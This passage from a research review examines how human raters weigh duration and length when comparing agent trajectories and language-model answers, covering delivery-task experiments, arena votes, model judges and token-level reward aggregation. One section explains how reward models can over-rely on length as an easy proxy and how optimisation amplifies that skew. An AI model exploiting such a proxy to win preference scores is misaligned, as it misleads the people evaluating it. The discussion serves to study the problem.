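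The summing model also requires raters to use the difference in length once they see it. People who saw the cropped charts could see length clearly, but they still made mostly averaging and peak-end judgements. The closest equivalent for video would be a timeline that marks each stumble in red. If the timeline is stretched to the same width for every clip, the amount of red shows the share of the clip the robot spends stumbling. If both clips use the same time scale, it shows how many seconds the robot spends stumbling. The chart results suggest that raters would count length more in the second case, and an experimenter could test this by showing the same pairs with each timeline.

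Experience might have a similar effect. After a thousand clips of one robot, a rater knows how long a clip normally lasts and can recognise a long one even when it is shown alone. The familiarity experiments support this prediction, but a rater learns to recognise long clips only if the lengths in the dataset vary.

Replay probably matters less than one might expect. Poor memory cannot explain why students neglected duration when they had the whole list of numbers in front of them. People may also form their judgement before they have to recall anything. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, showed 135 people sequences of seven numbers, one at a time. Those who knew they would only have to recall the numbers remembered 61 per cent of them, while those who might instead be asked for the value of the sequence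 remembered 50 per cent, apparently because they were already evaluating it as the numbers appeared.

The experiment doesn't show that people average by choice, because the instructions defined the value of a sequence as its average and every sequence had the same length. If raters keep a running impression of how well the robot is walking, a replay lets them form the same impression again. Replay would help more with details they had missed, such as a brief slip in the middle of a clip.

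The rater's lack of personal involvement is another reason to expect length to matter. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, found that people who value something by feeling pay little attention to how much of it there is, while people who calculate pay more. People are more likely to calculate when something arouses little emotion, and a simulated robot arouses less than an amputation film. *When Is More Better?* (2005) lists reliance on feeling, low evaluability and separate evaluation as causes of insensitivity to quantity, and clip labelling seems to weaken all three. Yet the colonoscopy physicians and the readers of discomfort ratings weren't suffering either, and they largely ignored duration.

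The wording of the question could lead raters either to count length or to ignore it. A rater asked "Which robot walks better?" can properly ignore length. Asking "Which robot would you rather have working for you until its clip ends?" makes the amount of work relevant, much as a price did in Ariely and Loewenstein's experiment. A study of well-being (Back, 2025) provides some indirect support. It did not test duration, but it found that the influence of peaks and endings on people's judgements depended on whether the question was global or specific.

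Asking people to rate a total may not be enough to make them account for duration. Ariely and colleagues agreed that instructions to rate something like "total pain" are hard to write and hard to follow. The colonoscopy patients neglected duration even when rating total pain.

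## Human comparisons of agent trajectories

Knox and colleagues' delivery task comes close to testing duration neglect with recordings of an agent. The raters knew what every move was worth, and some of the segments they compared ended after one or two moves instead of three.

### Judging a delivery van

The van's map is a ten-by-ten grid with ordinary road, brick, coins, roadblocks, sheep and a destination. A move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A roadblock costs another 1, and a sheep costs 50. The raters learned all the rewards as dollar amounts, with the aim of making as much money as possible, and drove the van themselves on practice maps. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments by choosing left, right, "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

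Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They excluded 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences. These conditions should have favoured summing, because the raters understood the rewards and thought of them as money, which people seem more inclined to add up than discomfort.

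The summing model nevertheless described the raters' choices less well than the regret model did. The researchers gave each model the true rewards and calculated its average log loss on the raters' answers, where lower is better. A model that gave even odds on every pair would score 0.69. The summing model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they typically gave the rater's actual answer probabilities of 54 and 56 per cent, so neither predicts individual choices well.

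The size of the gap is partly due to the researchers' choice to include many pairs on which the two models disagree. But the raters also used information that a sum leaves out. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, their choices still correlated with how much the van's position had improved or worsened during the segment, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

A more flexible formula gave separate weights to the partial return, the value of the final state and the value of the starting state. Summing uses only the partial return. Regret gives all three equal weight but counts the starting value against the segment. When the weights were scaled so that partial return counts as 1, the best fit was 0.94 for the final state and −0.53 for the starting state. With these weights, the penalty fell to 0.55. The raters gave almost full weight to where the van ended up and about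 half weight to where it had started.

The weight on the starting state affects predictions for segments of unequal length. For example, the last three moves of a perfect journey on ordinary road cost $2 more than the last move alone, but they start from a position worth $2 less. Regret predicts a tie, while summing the costs of the moves predicts a preference for the shorter segment. With the fitted weights, the lower starting value offsets only about half of the extra cost, so the weights predict that raters would choose the shorter segment about 58% of the time. This prediction is an extrapolation, because the weights come mostly from segments with equal numbers of moves.

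### The second round of labels

The first round supplied 1,437 of the preferences, and both segments in each pair had the same number of moves before any ending. The summing model learned such poor rewards from these data that Knox and colleagues collected a second round specifically to improve its results.

In some of the new pairs, one segment reached an ending and the other did not. For the others, the researchers took a three-move segment that reached the destination or a sheep on its last move, and copied it without its first one or two moves. The van in the copy reached the same ending sooner, and empty steps filled the remaining time. Raters compared the copy with the original, so the two segments differed only in the removed moves.

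The size of the second round is uncertain. The paper gives it as 311 preferences, but 1,437 and 311 make 1,748, and a total of 1,812 would require 375. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report 375 second-round pairs, judged by eight people, for a control group that followed the same procedure. So 311 is probably a mistake, and the two papers may share some of their data. If they do, only eight people judged the early-ending pairs.

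Including the early-ending pairs greatly improved the summing model's results. Knox and colleagues scored each learned reward function by the true return of the best route under it, with 0 for random driving and 1 for optimal driving. From the first round alone, the summing model scored −12.7 and the regret model 0.999. Both scores stayed the same when the researchers added the second round without the early-ending pairs. With those pairs included, both models led to near-optimal routes whenever they learned from about 180 or more preferences.

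A van that drives straight into the nearest sheep loses little more than $50, while one that never finishes loses about $1,000 at this task's discount factor of 0.999. Only a van that hardly ever finishes could therefore score as low as −12.7, so the summing model had probably learned a positive reward for driving, which is the constant shift that cannot be detected from equal-length comparisons.

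### Whether the raters counted the moves

The early-ending pairs added human choices between more and fewer moves, but they also added steps after the ending, whose reward the researchers had fixed at zero. That fixed reward gives the model a reference point whatever the raters choose. It is therefore unclear whether the model learned to penalize moves because the raters weighed the extra ones.

If the raters had ignored the extra moves completely, the summing model would have assigned a value of about zero to an ordinary move. On a map without coins, this would do little harm, because discounting would still favour short routes.

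Coins make the test stricter. If an ordinary move carries a penalty of s and a coin adds k, a round trip between plain road and a coin earns k − 2s, and repeating it forever is worth about 500(k − 2s) at this discount factor. If the destination is worth 50, the van delivers only when k − 2s is below about 0.1. A model that had learned the coin's true value of 1 would therefore need a penalty of at least 0.45 per move. If it had learned that coins are worth almost nothing, the van could still deliver with almost no penalty per move. The good routes show that the penalty was not much too small relative to the learned value of a coin, but they don't show that the penalty was right.

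Even a realistic cost per move would not prove that the raters were summing rewards. Three direct moves to the destination on ordinary road have a sum of 48 and a mean of 16, while the last move alone has a sum and mean of 50. Raters who sum and raters who average would therefore both prefer the last move alone. A rater who looks for mistakes would have no preference here, but would also choose the shorter segment if one of the first two moves had been wasted, as when the van doubles back.

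Summing and averaging predict different choices between segments that end at a sheep. A three-move segment totals −52 and a segment with only the last move totals −50, so a rater who sums again prefers the shorter one. The means are −17.3 and −50, so a rater who averages should prefer the longer one. A peak-end rater rates them equally, because the collision is both the worst moment and the last in each segment. These predictions assume that raters disregard the empty steps after the ending. A rater who includes those steps in the average as zeros makes the same choices as one who sums.

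Knox and colleagues plot the proportions of raters who chose each segment, grouping pairs by their differences in return and in state value. They also released the data, so someone could count the choices for sheep and destination endings separately without running a new experiment. The result would be rough, because there are fewer than 375 early-ending pairs, from perhaps eight people.

A later result shows that the summing model needs only a little information about length to improve. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge segments by the sum of their rewards, but the summing model still learned poor rewards from their choices. The paper treats the two segments in each pair as equally long, but in 72 of the 500 pairs, the van in one segment reached an ending early. The researchers suspected that the data contained too few early endings of the right kind.

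To test this, the researchers added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination in fewer than three moves and the other was still driving after three. They labeled these pairs by applying the summing formula to the true rewards, not by asking people. The summing model then led to near-optimal routes more often, for every dataset and every size of training set. But a delivery is worth $50 and three ordinary moves cost $3, so anyone who prefers delivering to driving would have given the same 50 answers, whether or not they counted the moves.

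### Displays, training and questions

Those experiments mainly tested whether an interface can make people follow the preference model that a learning algorithm assumes. The table shows how often raters chose the segment that a given rule ranks higher, with and without each change. In each cell, the first figure is for a control group and the second is for raters whom the researchers tried to move towards that rule.

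| Change | People per group | Agreement with summing | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying each segment's sum or regret | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people in the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a different task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, regret matched people's choices better than summing did. This partly answers the objection about hand-picked pairs, because the segments in the training and question experiments came mostly from random moves. But the two segments in each of those pairs started in the same place, so the experiments do not test whether raters allow for a worse starting point.

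Displaying the numbers had a large effect even though nobody told the raters to use them. In the training, by contrast, people learned to calculate a "score so far", practised on 18 pairs with feedback on 12 of them, and heard which other ways of choosing to avoid. The question also changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one asking which path had the highest score so far, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from that of the new wording.

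The raters who learned to sum only partly agreed with the rule. They were asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher sum was better, and their average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). Raters trained in regret gave their own rule an average of 6.3. People can evidently apply a rule that they only half accept. Their choices then suit the learning algorithm better, but they are weaker evidence of how people judge behaviour without such training.

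Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards summing by about ten percentage points, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not increase agreement with regret. In a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, new wordings did not reliably change agreement with the intended rules. The significance tests treated each choice as a separate observation, although nine people made about 50 choices each, so one or two unusual people could have produced much of the ten-point shift.

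For clips of unequal length, showing raters the summed reward would automatically account for duration, but calculating it requires the true reward function, which the algorithm is supposed to learn. A clock or step counter would show duration without it. Another option is to ask a question that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered but did not use: "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" Asking this would direct raters to disregard the future, so a tie between a long good clip and a short one would be harder to explain by what they expect to happen next.

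### Clips that repeat

The peak-end rule has influenced at least one interface for comparing agents. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learned rewards as a decision tree, which a person can read and check. They showed each pair of clips side by side, looped them endlessly, and set no time limit. They hoped that letting people review every part of each clip would partly counter the peak-end effect.

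The study collected choices from 62 people on four simulated tasks. The learned rewards produced good behaviour in landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole, but not in a maze or a task with a small car. These results don't show whether the loops worked, because the tasks differed in many other ways.

The failure in the maze shows how hard it would be to detect a peak-end effect from the learned rewards alone. The agent had to reach some food, but the model also rewarded a large area around it. Bewley and Lecue attribute this to their data, in which most agents that entered the area went on to reach the food, and to their method, which spreads credit evenly over the steps of an episode. Raters who looked only at the ending could have produced the same result, since their approval of the final step would also have been spread over the earlier steps.

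All episodes in this study had a fixed length. Looping clips of unequal length could encourage duration neglect. If a five-second clip and a ten-second clip both loop, the rater sees the short one twice for every showing of the long one, and both robots are always moving. Unless the restart is obvious, nothing on the screen shows that one clip is shorter. Restarting both clips only when the longer one ends would keep the difference visible.

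According to Bewley and Lecue, the advantage of assuming that people accurately add up the value of every step is "simplicity and mathematical convenience", not psychological evidence. They acknowledge that the assumption may seriously misrepresent how people judge.

### An experiment that varies length within a pair

A brief search found no study that varied the lengths of the two segments in a pair while holding their quality fixed. Knox and colleagues tried segments of 1 to 20 moves in simulations, but both segments in a pair always had the same length. The recent methods of Taranovic and colleagues and *SP3O* also use one common length. The early-ending pairs come closest to a direct test, but their shorter segment always ends with the same event as the longer one. That event is worth $50 either way, far more than the one or two moves that distinguish the segments.

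A direct test could use four clips of a walking robot, showing good or bad walking for ten or twenty strides, which make six pairs. The table shows how often raters would choose the first clip in each pair under four accounts. As in the earlier examples, the numbers assume log-odds of 2 for good-10 over bad-10. In the last column, raters judge quality ignoring length, and then each extra stride adds 0.1 to the log-odds of choosing the longer clip.

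| First clip against second | Summing | Ignoring length | Counting mistakes | Length as a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-20 against good-10 | 73% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Bad-20 against bad-10 | 27% | 50% | 12% | 73% |
| Good-10 against bad-10 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Good-20 against bad-20 | 98% | 88% | 98% | 88% |
| Good-20 against bad-10 | 95% | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| Good-10 against bad-20 | 95% | 88% | 98% | 73% |

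The first two rows are the most informative about length. The two pairs with equal lengths set the scale and show whether people become surer when both clips are longer. If people sum over each clip, they should become surer, but a simpler explanation predicts the same result: a longer clip gives a clearer view of how the robot walks. That result alone would therefore do little to distinguish the two explanations.

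Holding quality fixed is easier with a walking robot than with film. A steady gait repeats, so the same controller can produce ten strides or twenty, and the experimenter can cut both clips at the same point in the stride. The bad clips should show a constant limp rather than a fall, because a fall creates a peak and usually ends the clip. A separate group should rate the clips moment by moment, as Fredrickson and Kahneman's viewers did, to check that a limp doesn't become more irritating as it continues. After each choice, some raters should also say which clip was longer. Otherwise a tie could mean either that they ignored the difference in length or that they didn't notice it.

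An experiment could separate duration neglect from expectations about the robot's future by varying what labellers are told. Some would be told that each robot switches off when its clip ends, others that it carries on, and the rest nothing, as in ordinary labelling. Within each of these conditions, one group would judge which robot walks better and another which robot did more good work, making six groups in total. If length affects only the answers to the second question, labellers can take length into account but don't do so when asked about quality.

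Later versions could compare playing the clips at the same time, one after the other, or in loops. They could also vary how many pairs of unequal length each person sees, to test Kahneman's objection to within-subject designs.

The number of raters needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If people divide the sum by the square root of the length, they will choose good-20 over good-10 about 60 per cent of the time. Roughly 200 independent choices would give an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing this from an even split. If they come closer to averaging and choose it 55 per cent of the time, about 800 would be needed. More are needed when the same person makes several choices, because those choices are not independent. With ten choices per person and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the 800 rises to about 1,500, or 150 people in each group.

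An even split among these people could also occur if half of them favoured longer clips and half favoured shorter ones. Researchers therefore need to analyse each person's choices separately, as Liersch and McKenzie did in their replication. Letting raters answer "same" would also help, because those who see no difference would not have to guess.

Running the same design on a driving task with dollar values for every move would remove doubt about how good each step seemed to the rater. It would also show how far results from raters who are taught the rewards apply to ordinary labelling, where nobody tells the rater what a step is worth. If people add up the dollars but ignore the length of the walking clips, experiments like the delivery task make the summing model look more accurate than it is in practice.

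## Length preferences in feedback on language models

People who compare written answers routinely judge answers of unequal length, and they seem to favour longer ones rather than neglect length. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) found that length partly explained which summaries people preferred. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) attributed much of the apparent benefit of training on preferences to longer answers. Newer data can be used to estimate how large the preference is after accounting for other differences between the answers.

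### How strongly people favour longer answers

Most of the recent evidence comes from arenas, websites where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, ran one at a conference and online to compare ten assistants that AI agents had trained. The longer answer won 72 per cent of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. It won 57 per cent when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other and 81 per cent when more than 6.7 times as long.

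These figures overstate the effect of length, because the better assistants also wrote more. Across the ten assistants, median answer length and rating had a rank correlation of 0.78. The lowest-rated assistant wrote fewer than 150 characters in 21 per cent of its answers, and voters may have rejected those answers because they were incomplete.

To separate length from other differences, Huang and colleagues gave each assistant its own rating and added terms for differences in length, list items, headers and bold text. In the first round of votes, the coefficient for length was 0.17 per standard deviation, so the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins about 54 per cent of the time, though the estimate is compatible with no effect. In a second round, after the agents had retrained their assistants, the coefficient was 0.39, or about 60 per cent. Arena.ai, the public arena whose method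 they followed, published a value of 0.25 in 2024, or about 56 per cent.

A much larger set of votes comes from compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 127,092 of these votes, covering 116 models. With the model, formatting, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure held fixed, an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 8.3 per cent, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of winning to 52 per cent. This is probably an underestimate, because one of the vocabulary measures is the share of distinct words, which falls automatically as a text gets longer. The estimated effect of that measure may therefore include part of the effect of length.

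Length had very different effects in two datasets of experts' choices between scientific answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a dataset of choices by 102 researchers. Length had no reliable effect once the analysis controlled for citations and for unique content, meaning the share of an answer that the other answer does not cover. In ResearchQA, a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by specialists, an extra standard deviation of length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points. All 169 comparisons were between the same two models, however, so this effect may partly reflect which model wrote the answer.

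The table puts these estimates on a common scale, starting from an even chance of winning. The comparison is rough because the arenas run by Huang and colleagues and Arena.ai measured relative differences in length, while the other analyses measured absolute differences.

| Votes | Held fixed besides the model | Wins for an answer one standard deviation longer |
|---|---|---|
| RSI Arena, first round | Lists, headers, bold text | 54% (49 to 59) |
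| RSI Arena, second round | Lists, headers, bold text | 60% (56 to 64) |
| Arena.ai, 2024 | Lists, headers, bold text | 56% |
| French arena | Formatting, readability, vocabulary, sentence structure | 52% (51 to 53) |
| SciArena | Citations, unique content | 49%, not reliably different from 50% |
| ResearchQA (model not held fixed) | Citations, unique content | 71% |

Apart from ResearchQA, the adjusted preference for longer answers is modest. None of these analyses found a type of task in which people clearly prefer shorter answers, though they hardly tested for one. Zilinskas and colleagues separated votes by task only when studying formatting. In the test set of Wang and colleagues, good refusals by software agents tended to be short, but language models, rather than people, labeled which refusals were good.

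### Model judges

Developers often have a language model compare answers because it is cheaper than asking people. Hou and colleagues gave four such judges the pairs of answers that the experts had seen. On ResearchQA, an extra standard deviation of length raised an answer's chance of winning by 9.1 points with Llama, 11.2 with Gemma and 5.9 with Qwen. These three models also favoured longer answers on SciArena, where the researchers who judged the answers had shown no such preference. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically as a reward model, hardly responded to length in either dataset. An instruction meant to counter length bias left at least 97 per cent of the judges' decisions unchanged.

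*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) used votes from Chatbot Arena and also found that people and model judges weigh length differently. The discrepancy was nearly four times as large for GPT-4.1-nano as for GPT-4.1.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians, and had each model rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the order of presentation. In simulated consultations with patients, the improvement was between 1.7 and 3.0 places. The longer answers may really have been better, and the judges' criteria included completeness. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so their judgements cannot yet be used to check this.

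*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality by using two kinds of longer answer. Some were shorter answers with filler added, and others were complete answers paired with truncated copies. A judge that chose only by length would prefer the longer answer in both cases. Claude slightly penalised the filler (−0.12 on the paper's measure of bias) and preferred the complete answer to the truncated one 96 per cent of the time. All five judges in the study could recognise a complete answer.

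Other model judges do worse. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long clinical answers received high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. Results for one model judge are therefore weak evidence about another, and even weaker evidence about people.

### Why favouring length does not contradict duration neglect

Fredrickson and Kahneman's longer film clips mostly showed more of the same thing, but a longer answer usually adds a reason, example or warning, so it differs from the shorter one in content as well as length. The closest textual equivalent of their longer clips would be an answer that makes the same points in more words.

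Another difference is that the film viewers reported how an episode had felt, whereas a voter in an arena chooses the more useful answer. Someone trying to fix a leaking tap can value a fourth suggestion without enjoying reading it. In this respect, the vote resembles the prices in Ariely and Loewenstein's experiment, which gave people a reason to consider quantity.

Token count is also a poor measure of how long a voter spends reading an answer. The median answer in the French data has 691 tokens, which would take a couple of minutes to read in full, but a voter can skim it or skip to the end. A voter can also see which answer is longer without reading either one. Two answers side by side in the same type resemble the full bar charts of Liersch and McKenzie, in which a longer episode filled more of the frame and duration had more influence on judgments.

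The number of tokens in an answer would correspond more closely to the time a person spends on it if the answer were spoken, because a listener cannot skim. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested audio models on pairs of spoken answers that had tied in quality, and every model tended to prefer the longer one. But a model does not listen to a recording in real time as a person does, so the same test with human listeners would be much closer to the psychological experiments.

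Duration neglect might even contribute to the preference for long answers. The main drawback of a long answer is the time it takes to read. If voters remember what they learned but give little weight to that time, they will count the benefit of the extra text and overlook its drawback. No study cited here tests this possibility, but it would explain how the same person could ignore duration and favour length.

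### Content, cue or sum

At least three explanations could account for voters' preference for longer answers. Voters may value the extra content, or they may take length as a sign of effort or knowledge without checking. They may also judge an answer by adding up the value of its parts, as the summing model assumes for the steps of a trajectory. All three would lead voters to favor an answer with an additional correct point, but their predictions differ for other kinds of added text.

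| Text added to the longer answer | Length as content | Length as a cue | Summing over parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new correct point | Prefer longer | Prefer longer | Prefer longer |
| The same point in other words | Tie | Prefer longer | Prefer longer |
| Filler that adds no information | Tie | Prefer longer | Tie |
| Further errors | Prefer shorter | Prefer longer | Prefer shorter |

Votes in the French arena are evidence against simple summing, in which equally good parts would count as much in a long answer as in a short one. Zilinskas and colleagues divided the battles into those with shorter answers and those with longer ones. An extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6 per cent among the shorter answers, but by only 6.3 per cent among the longer ones. This decline makes sense if voters want content, because most questions need only so much of it. It is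 also compatible with voters using length as a cue and judging it proportionally, since 100 extra words are easier to notice next to 100 than next to 1,000.

Citations in SciArena offer a small test of how people judge repetition. Researchers preferred answers that cited a greater variety of sources, but with variety and length held fixed, an extra standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points. At a given level of variety, more citations often means citing the same sources again. Someone who added up the value of every citation should not mark an answer down for repeating sources.

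If voters use length as a cue to quality, their preference for longer responses should weaken when they have other evidence. In the French arena, some people voted after one exchange and others after a longer conversation, when they had seen more of both models. Bold text was associated with 15.8 per cent higher odds of winning among the first group and 3.1 per cent among the second, which fits the prediction well. The figure for length fell only from 10.9 to 7.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that the preference for length is more than a first impression. But people chose whether to continue, so those who voted later may have had different questions or standards.

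Adjusting the arena's ranking for length, formatting and language did not bring it closer to tests of what the models can do. Across 38 models, the ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.72 before the adjustment and 0.64 after it. If length mainly misled voters, removing its influence should have raised the correlation. However, the difference is uncertain, and the adjustment removed much besides length, so this result does not support the cue explanation or rule it out.

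Collecting more votes would not remove the confounding in these comparisons. A model may write more when it knows more about a question, and less when it refuses or gets stuck. Giving every model its own rating accounts for its average quality but not for this variation between questions, so the estimated effect of length can include the effect of knowledge. Controlling for lists or unique content can lead to an underestimate instead, since longer answers may be better partly because they have room for them. The adjusted estimates could therefore be too high or too low, and finding out which requires deliberately changing the length of answers.

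### Lawyers and lengthened drafts

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, asked practising lawyers to compare drafts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 30 legal tasks, under instructions that set the quality to excellent, good or intermediate. The better draft was also longer in 99.3 per cent of pairs, and the lawyers chose it 66.9 per cent of the time.

Twelve of the lawyers later judged 300 of their pairs again. The excellent draft was unchanged, but the model had rewritten the weaker draft, which had been shorter, to be longer than the excellent one by about the same number of words. For example, a 600-word draft paired with a 1,200-word excellent draft would become about 1,800 words long. The excellent draft's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent, a drop of 26.7 points (95 per cent interval 11.3 to 41.1).

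Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent draft exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. On that assumption, they estimate that length accounts for about 66 per cent of the excellent draft's original advantage, and that this draft would win only 57 per cent of the time if both drafts were the same length.

The experiment shows that reversing which draft is longer can reverse the lawyers' preference, but this does not establish that they were biased, because the drafts' content was not held constant. A model that has to write three times as many words may analyse more clauses and exceptions. Yang and colleagues note that careful legal work may be inherently longer, and that rewriting a draft to hit a word count may change its quality in other ways.

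In the original comparisons, the lawyers seem to have responded to which draft was longer and hardly at all to how much longer it was. The better and usually longer draft won 64.0 per cent of the time when the drafts differed by no more than 337 words, and 65.7 per cent when they differed by at least 962. If the lawyers had added up the value of the extra text, and a gap of about 170 words was enough for a win rate of 64 per cent, a gap of 962 words should have produced a win rate of about 96 per cent.

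That pattern fits the use of length as a cue better than it fits a sum, and so does the speed of the judgements. The reported ratios and word gaps imply that the three drafts for a task typically totalled around 4,500 words. At the median time of 1.92 minutes per comparison, a lawyer would have spent under six minutes on the three comparisons. Reading all three drafts in that time would require roughly three times ordinary reading speed, so many lawyers must have skimmed. An experienced lawyer can skim for the clause that matters without judging by length, but skimming gives length more opportunity to influence the judgement. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French arena, acknowledges that some of its users may vote without reading both answers carefully.

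In the votes collected by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, the longer answer's share rose steadily with the ratio of the lengths. The answers in each pair came from different assistants, some of which often stopped after a sentence, so a large ratio was also a sign of a large difference in quality. In the legal experiment, one model wrote every draft, and even the weaker drafts were competent.

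### When the longer answer is a poor one

Because the weaker drafts were competent, the legal experiment also cannot distinguish lawyers who used length as a cue to quality from lawyers who summed the value of the text. Lengthening an adequate draft adds text of positive value, so both groups would prefer the longer version. As with clips of bad walking, the clearest test is a choice between a poor answer and a longer one with additional false statements or harmful advice.

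A brief search found no experiment that put this choice to people, and none in which people compared answers of different lengths with strictly the same content. Existing votes could provide a rough test if the effect of length were estimated separately for models with low and high ratings, as Zilinskas and colleagues did for bold text. They found that bold text raised the odds of winning by 20.3 per cent for low-rated models and 13.5 per cent for high-rated ones, so it seems to help weak models at least as much as strong ones. A better test of length would first check whether each answer is correct, because low-rated models still give many good answers.

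In the experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, some model judges gave high scores to long answers that addressed a different question. Such answers have no useful parts to add up, so neither summing nor content easily explains the scores, but the use of length as a cue for quality can. Not all models share this tendency, as Claude mildly disliked filler.

For people, content probably explains much of the preference for longer answers, especially when one answer is too short to be complete. The legal experiment suggests that people also use length as a cue when they have long documents and little time. Simple summing fits worst because it predicts a steady gain from each added part, and neither the French votes nor the legal comparisons show that pattern.

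### From a slight skew to a strong one

The skew towards length in a set of labels can be very small. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 training pairs. The preferred text was on average only 16 characters, or about three words, longer than the rejected text. A reward model trained on such labels can still develop a strong length bias, even if the raters have none.

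The first reason is that a reward model's scores lack the noise in people's choices. Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 55 per cent of the time, and a reward model learns nothing else about their choices. It will correctly predict a 55 per cent chance that raters choose the longer answer. But a training program that uses the model to pick the better answer takes the one with the higher score, which will always be the longer one.

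In practice, a reward model also learns something about quality, and the more it learns, the less often it favours the longer answer. If quality shifts the log-odds of a rater's choice by an amount that varies between pairs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and being longer always adds 0.2, raters will choose the longer answer 54 per cent of the time. A reward model that has learned both influences perfectly will score the longer answer higher in 58 per cent of pairs. If the differences in quality that it can detect have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the figure is 66 per cent, and at 0.1 it is 98 per cent. Because length is much easier to measure than quality, a weak reward model will tend to rely on length.

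Optimisation can then extend the error to answers longer than any the raters compared. If 100 extra tokens raise a short answer's log-odds of being preferred by 0.2, a reward model that extends the same slope will predict that 1,000 extra tokens raise them by 2, so that the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 88 per cent of the time. The French votes suggest that people's preference for length levels off well before that. Training a language model on these scores would still reward it for writing longer answers.

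Direct measurements of this amplification are scarce. Oprea and Bâra discuss it but do not compare the effect of length in the labels with its effect in a reward model trained on them. They report that giving the model an explicit measure of length raised its accuracy from 72 to 75 per cent, so length helped predict the labels despite the small average difference. The contrast between researchers and model judges on SciArena looks like amplification, but those judges had not been trained on the researchers' choices.

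Two results suggest that amplification is avoidable. Skywork showed almost no length preference despite being trained as a reward model. *WorldPM* (2025), a large-scale study of preference models, identifies length as the main stylistic influence on its evaluations but concludes that preference modelling "gradually overcomes length bias". Both results fit the arithmetic above, in which the skew shrinks as a model learns more about quality.

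Huang and colleagues studied AI agents that trained assistants directly on people's votes. Each agent received 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own assistant, with no hint that length mattered, and had three days to improve it. Five of the ten assistants ended up writing longer answers. The median answer from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's assistant grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the assistant's rating, controlling for length and formatting, rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below. Writing more was probably a real improvement for an assistant that had been answering in a sentence or two. GPT-6 Astra's assistant shortened its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with the reference model.

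## Training experiments that change how length is counted

Some reward models score each token, phrase or reasoning step instead of giving the whole answer one score. Their designers have to choose an aggregation function, the rule that combines these scores into one. The traditional choice is the sum. Replacing it takes only a few lines of code, so researchers can directly observe how a learner behaves when length affects the total score differently.

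### Four rules for scoring a text

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, compared four rules. If a text has T tokens with rewards r₁ to r_T, its score is one of the following:

- sum = Σ rₜ
- average = (C/T) × Σ rₜ
- soft maximum = C × β × log Σ exp(rₜ/β)
- soft minimum = −C × β × log Σ exp(−rₜ/β)

C is the mean length of the texts being compared, and it keeps the average on the same scale as the sum. As β gets smaller, the soft maximum depends more on the best token alone, and the soft minimum depends more on the worst token alone.

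Their first argument against the sum is that a summary is not better for being longer, whereas a robot that should stay on its feet deserves more reward the longer it does so. Their reward network gives every token a number between 0 and 1, so additional tokens raise the sum whatever they contain. The range contributes to this problem as much as the sum does. A network that could also give negative rewards could learn to penalize padding from preferences for shorter texts, but this one can at best give padding a reward of zero.

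They tested the rules by training a small language model to summarise news articles from two collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The model wrote several summaries of an article. They ranked these by Meteor score, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, and trained the reward network on the rankings. The table gives the resulting ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with the reference. It also shows how each rule scores texts of 5 and 15 tokens if every token has a reward of 1 and β is 2, the value in the experiment.

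| Rule | Score of 5 tokens | Score of 15 tokens | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 15 | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Soft maximum | 42 | 64 | 39.98 | 32.50 |
| Soft minimum | −22 | −44 | 40.78 | 33.57 |

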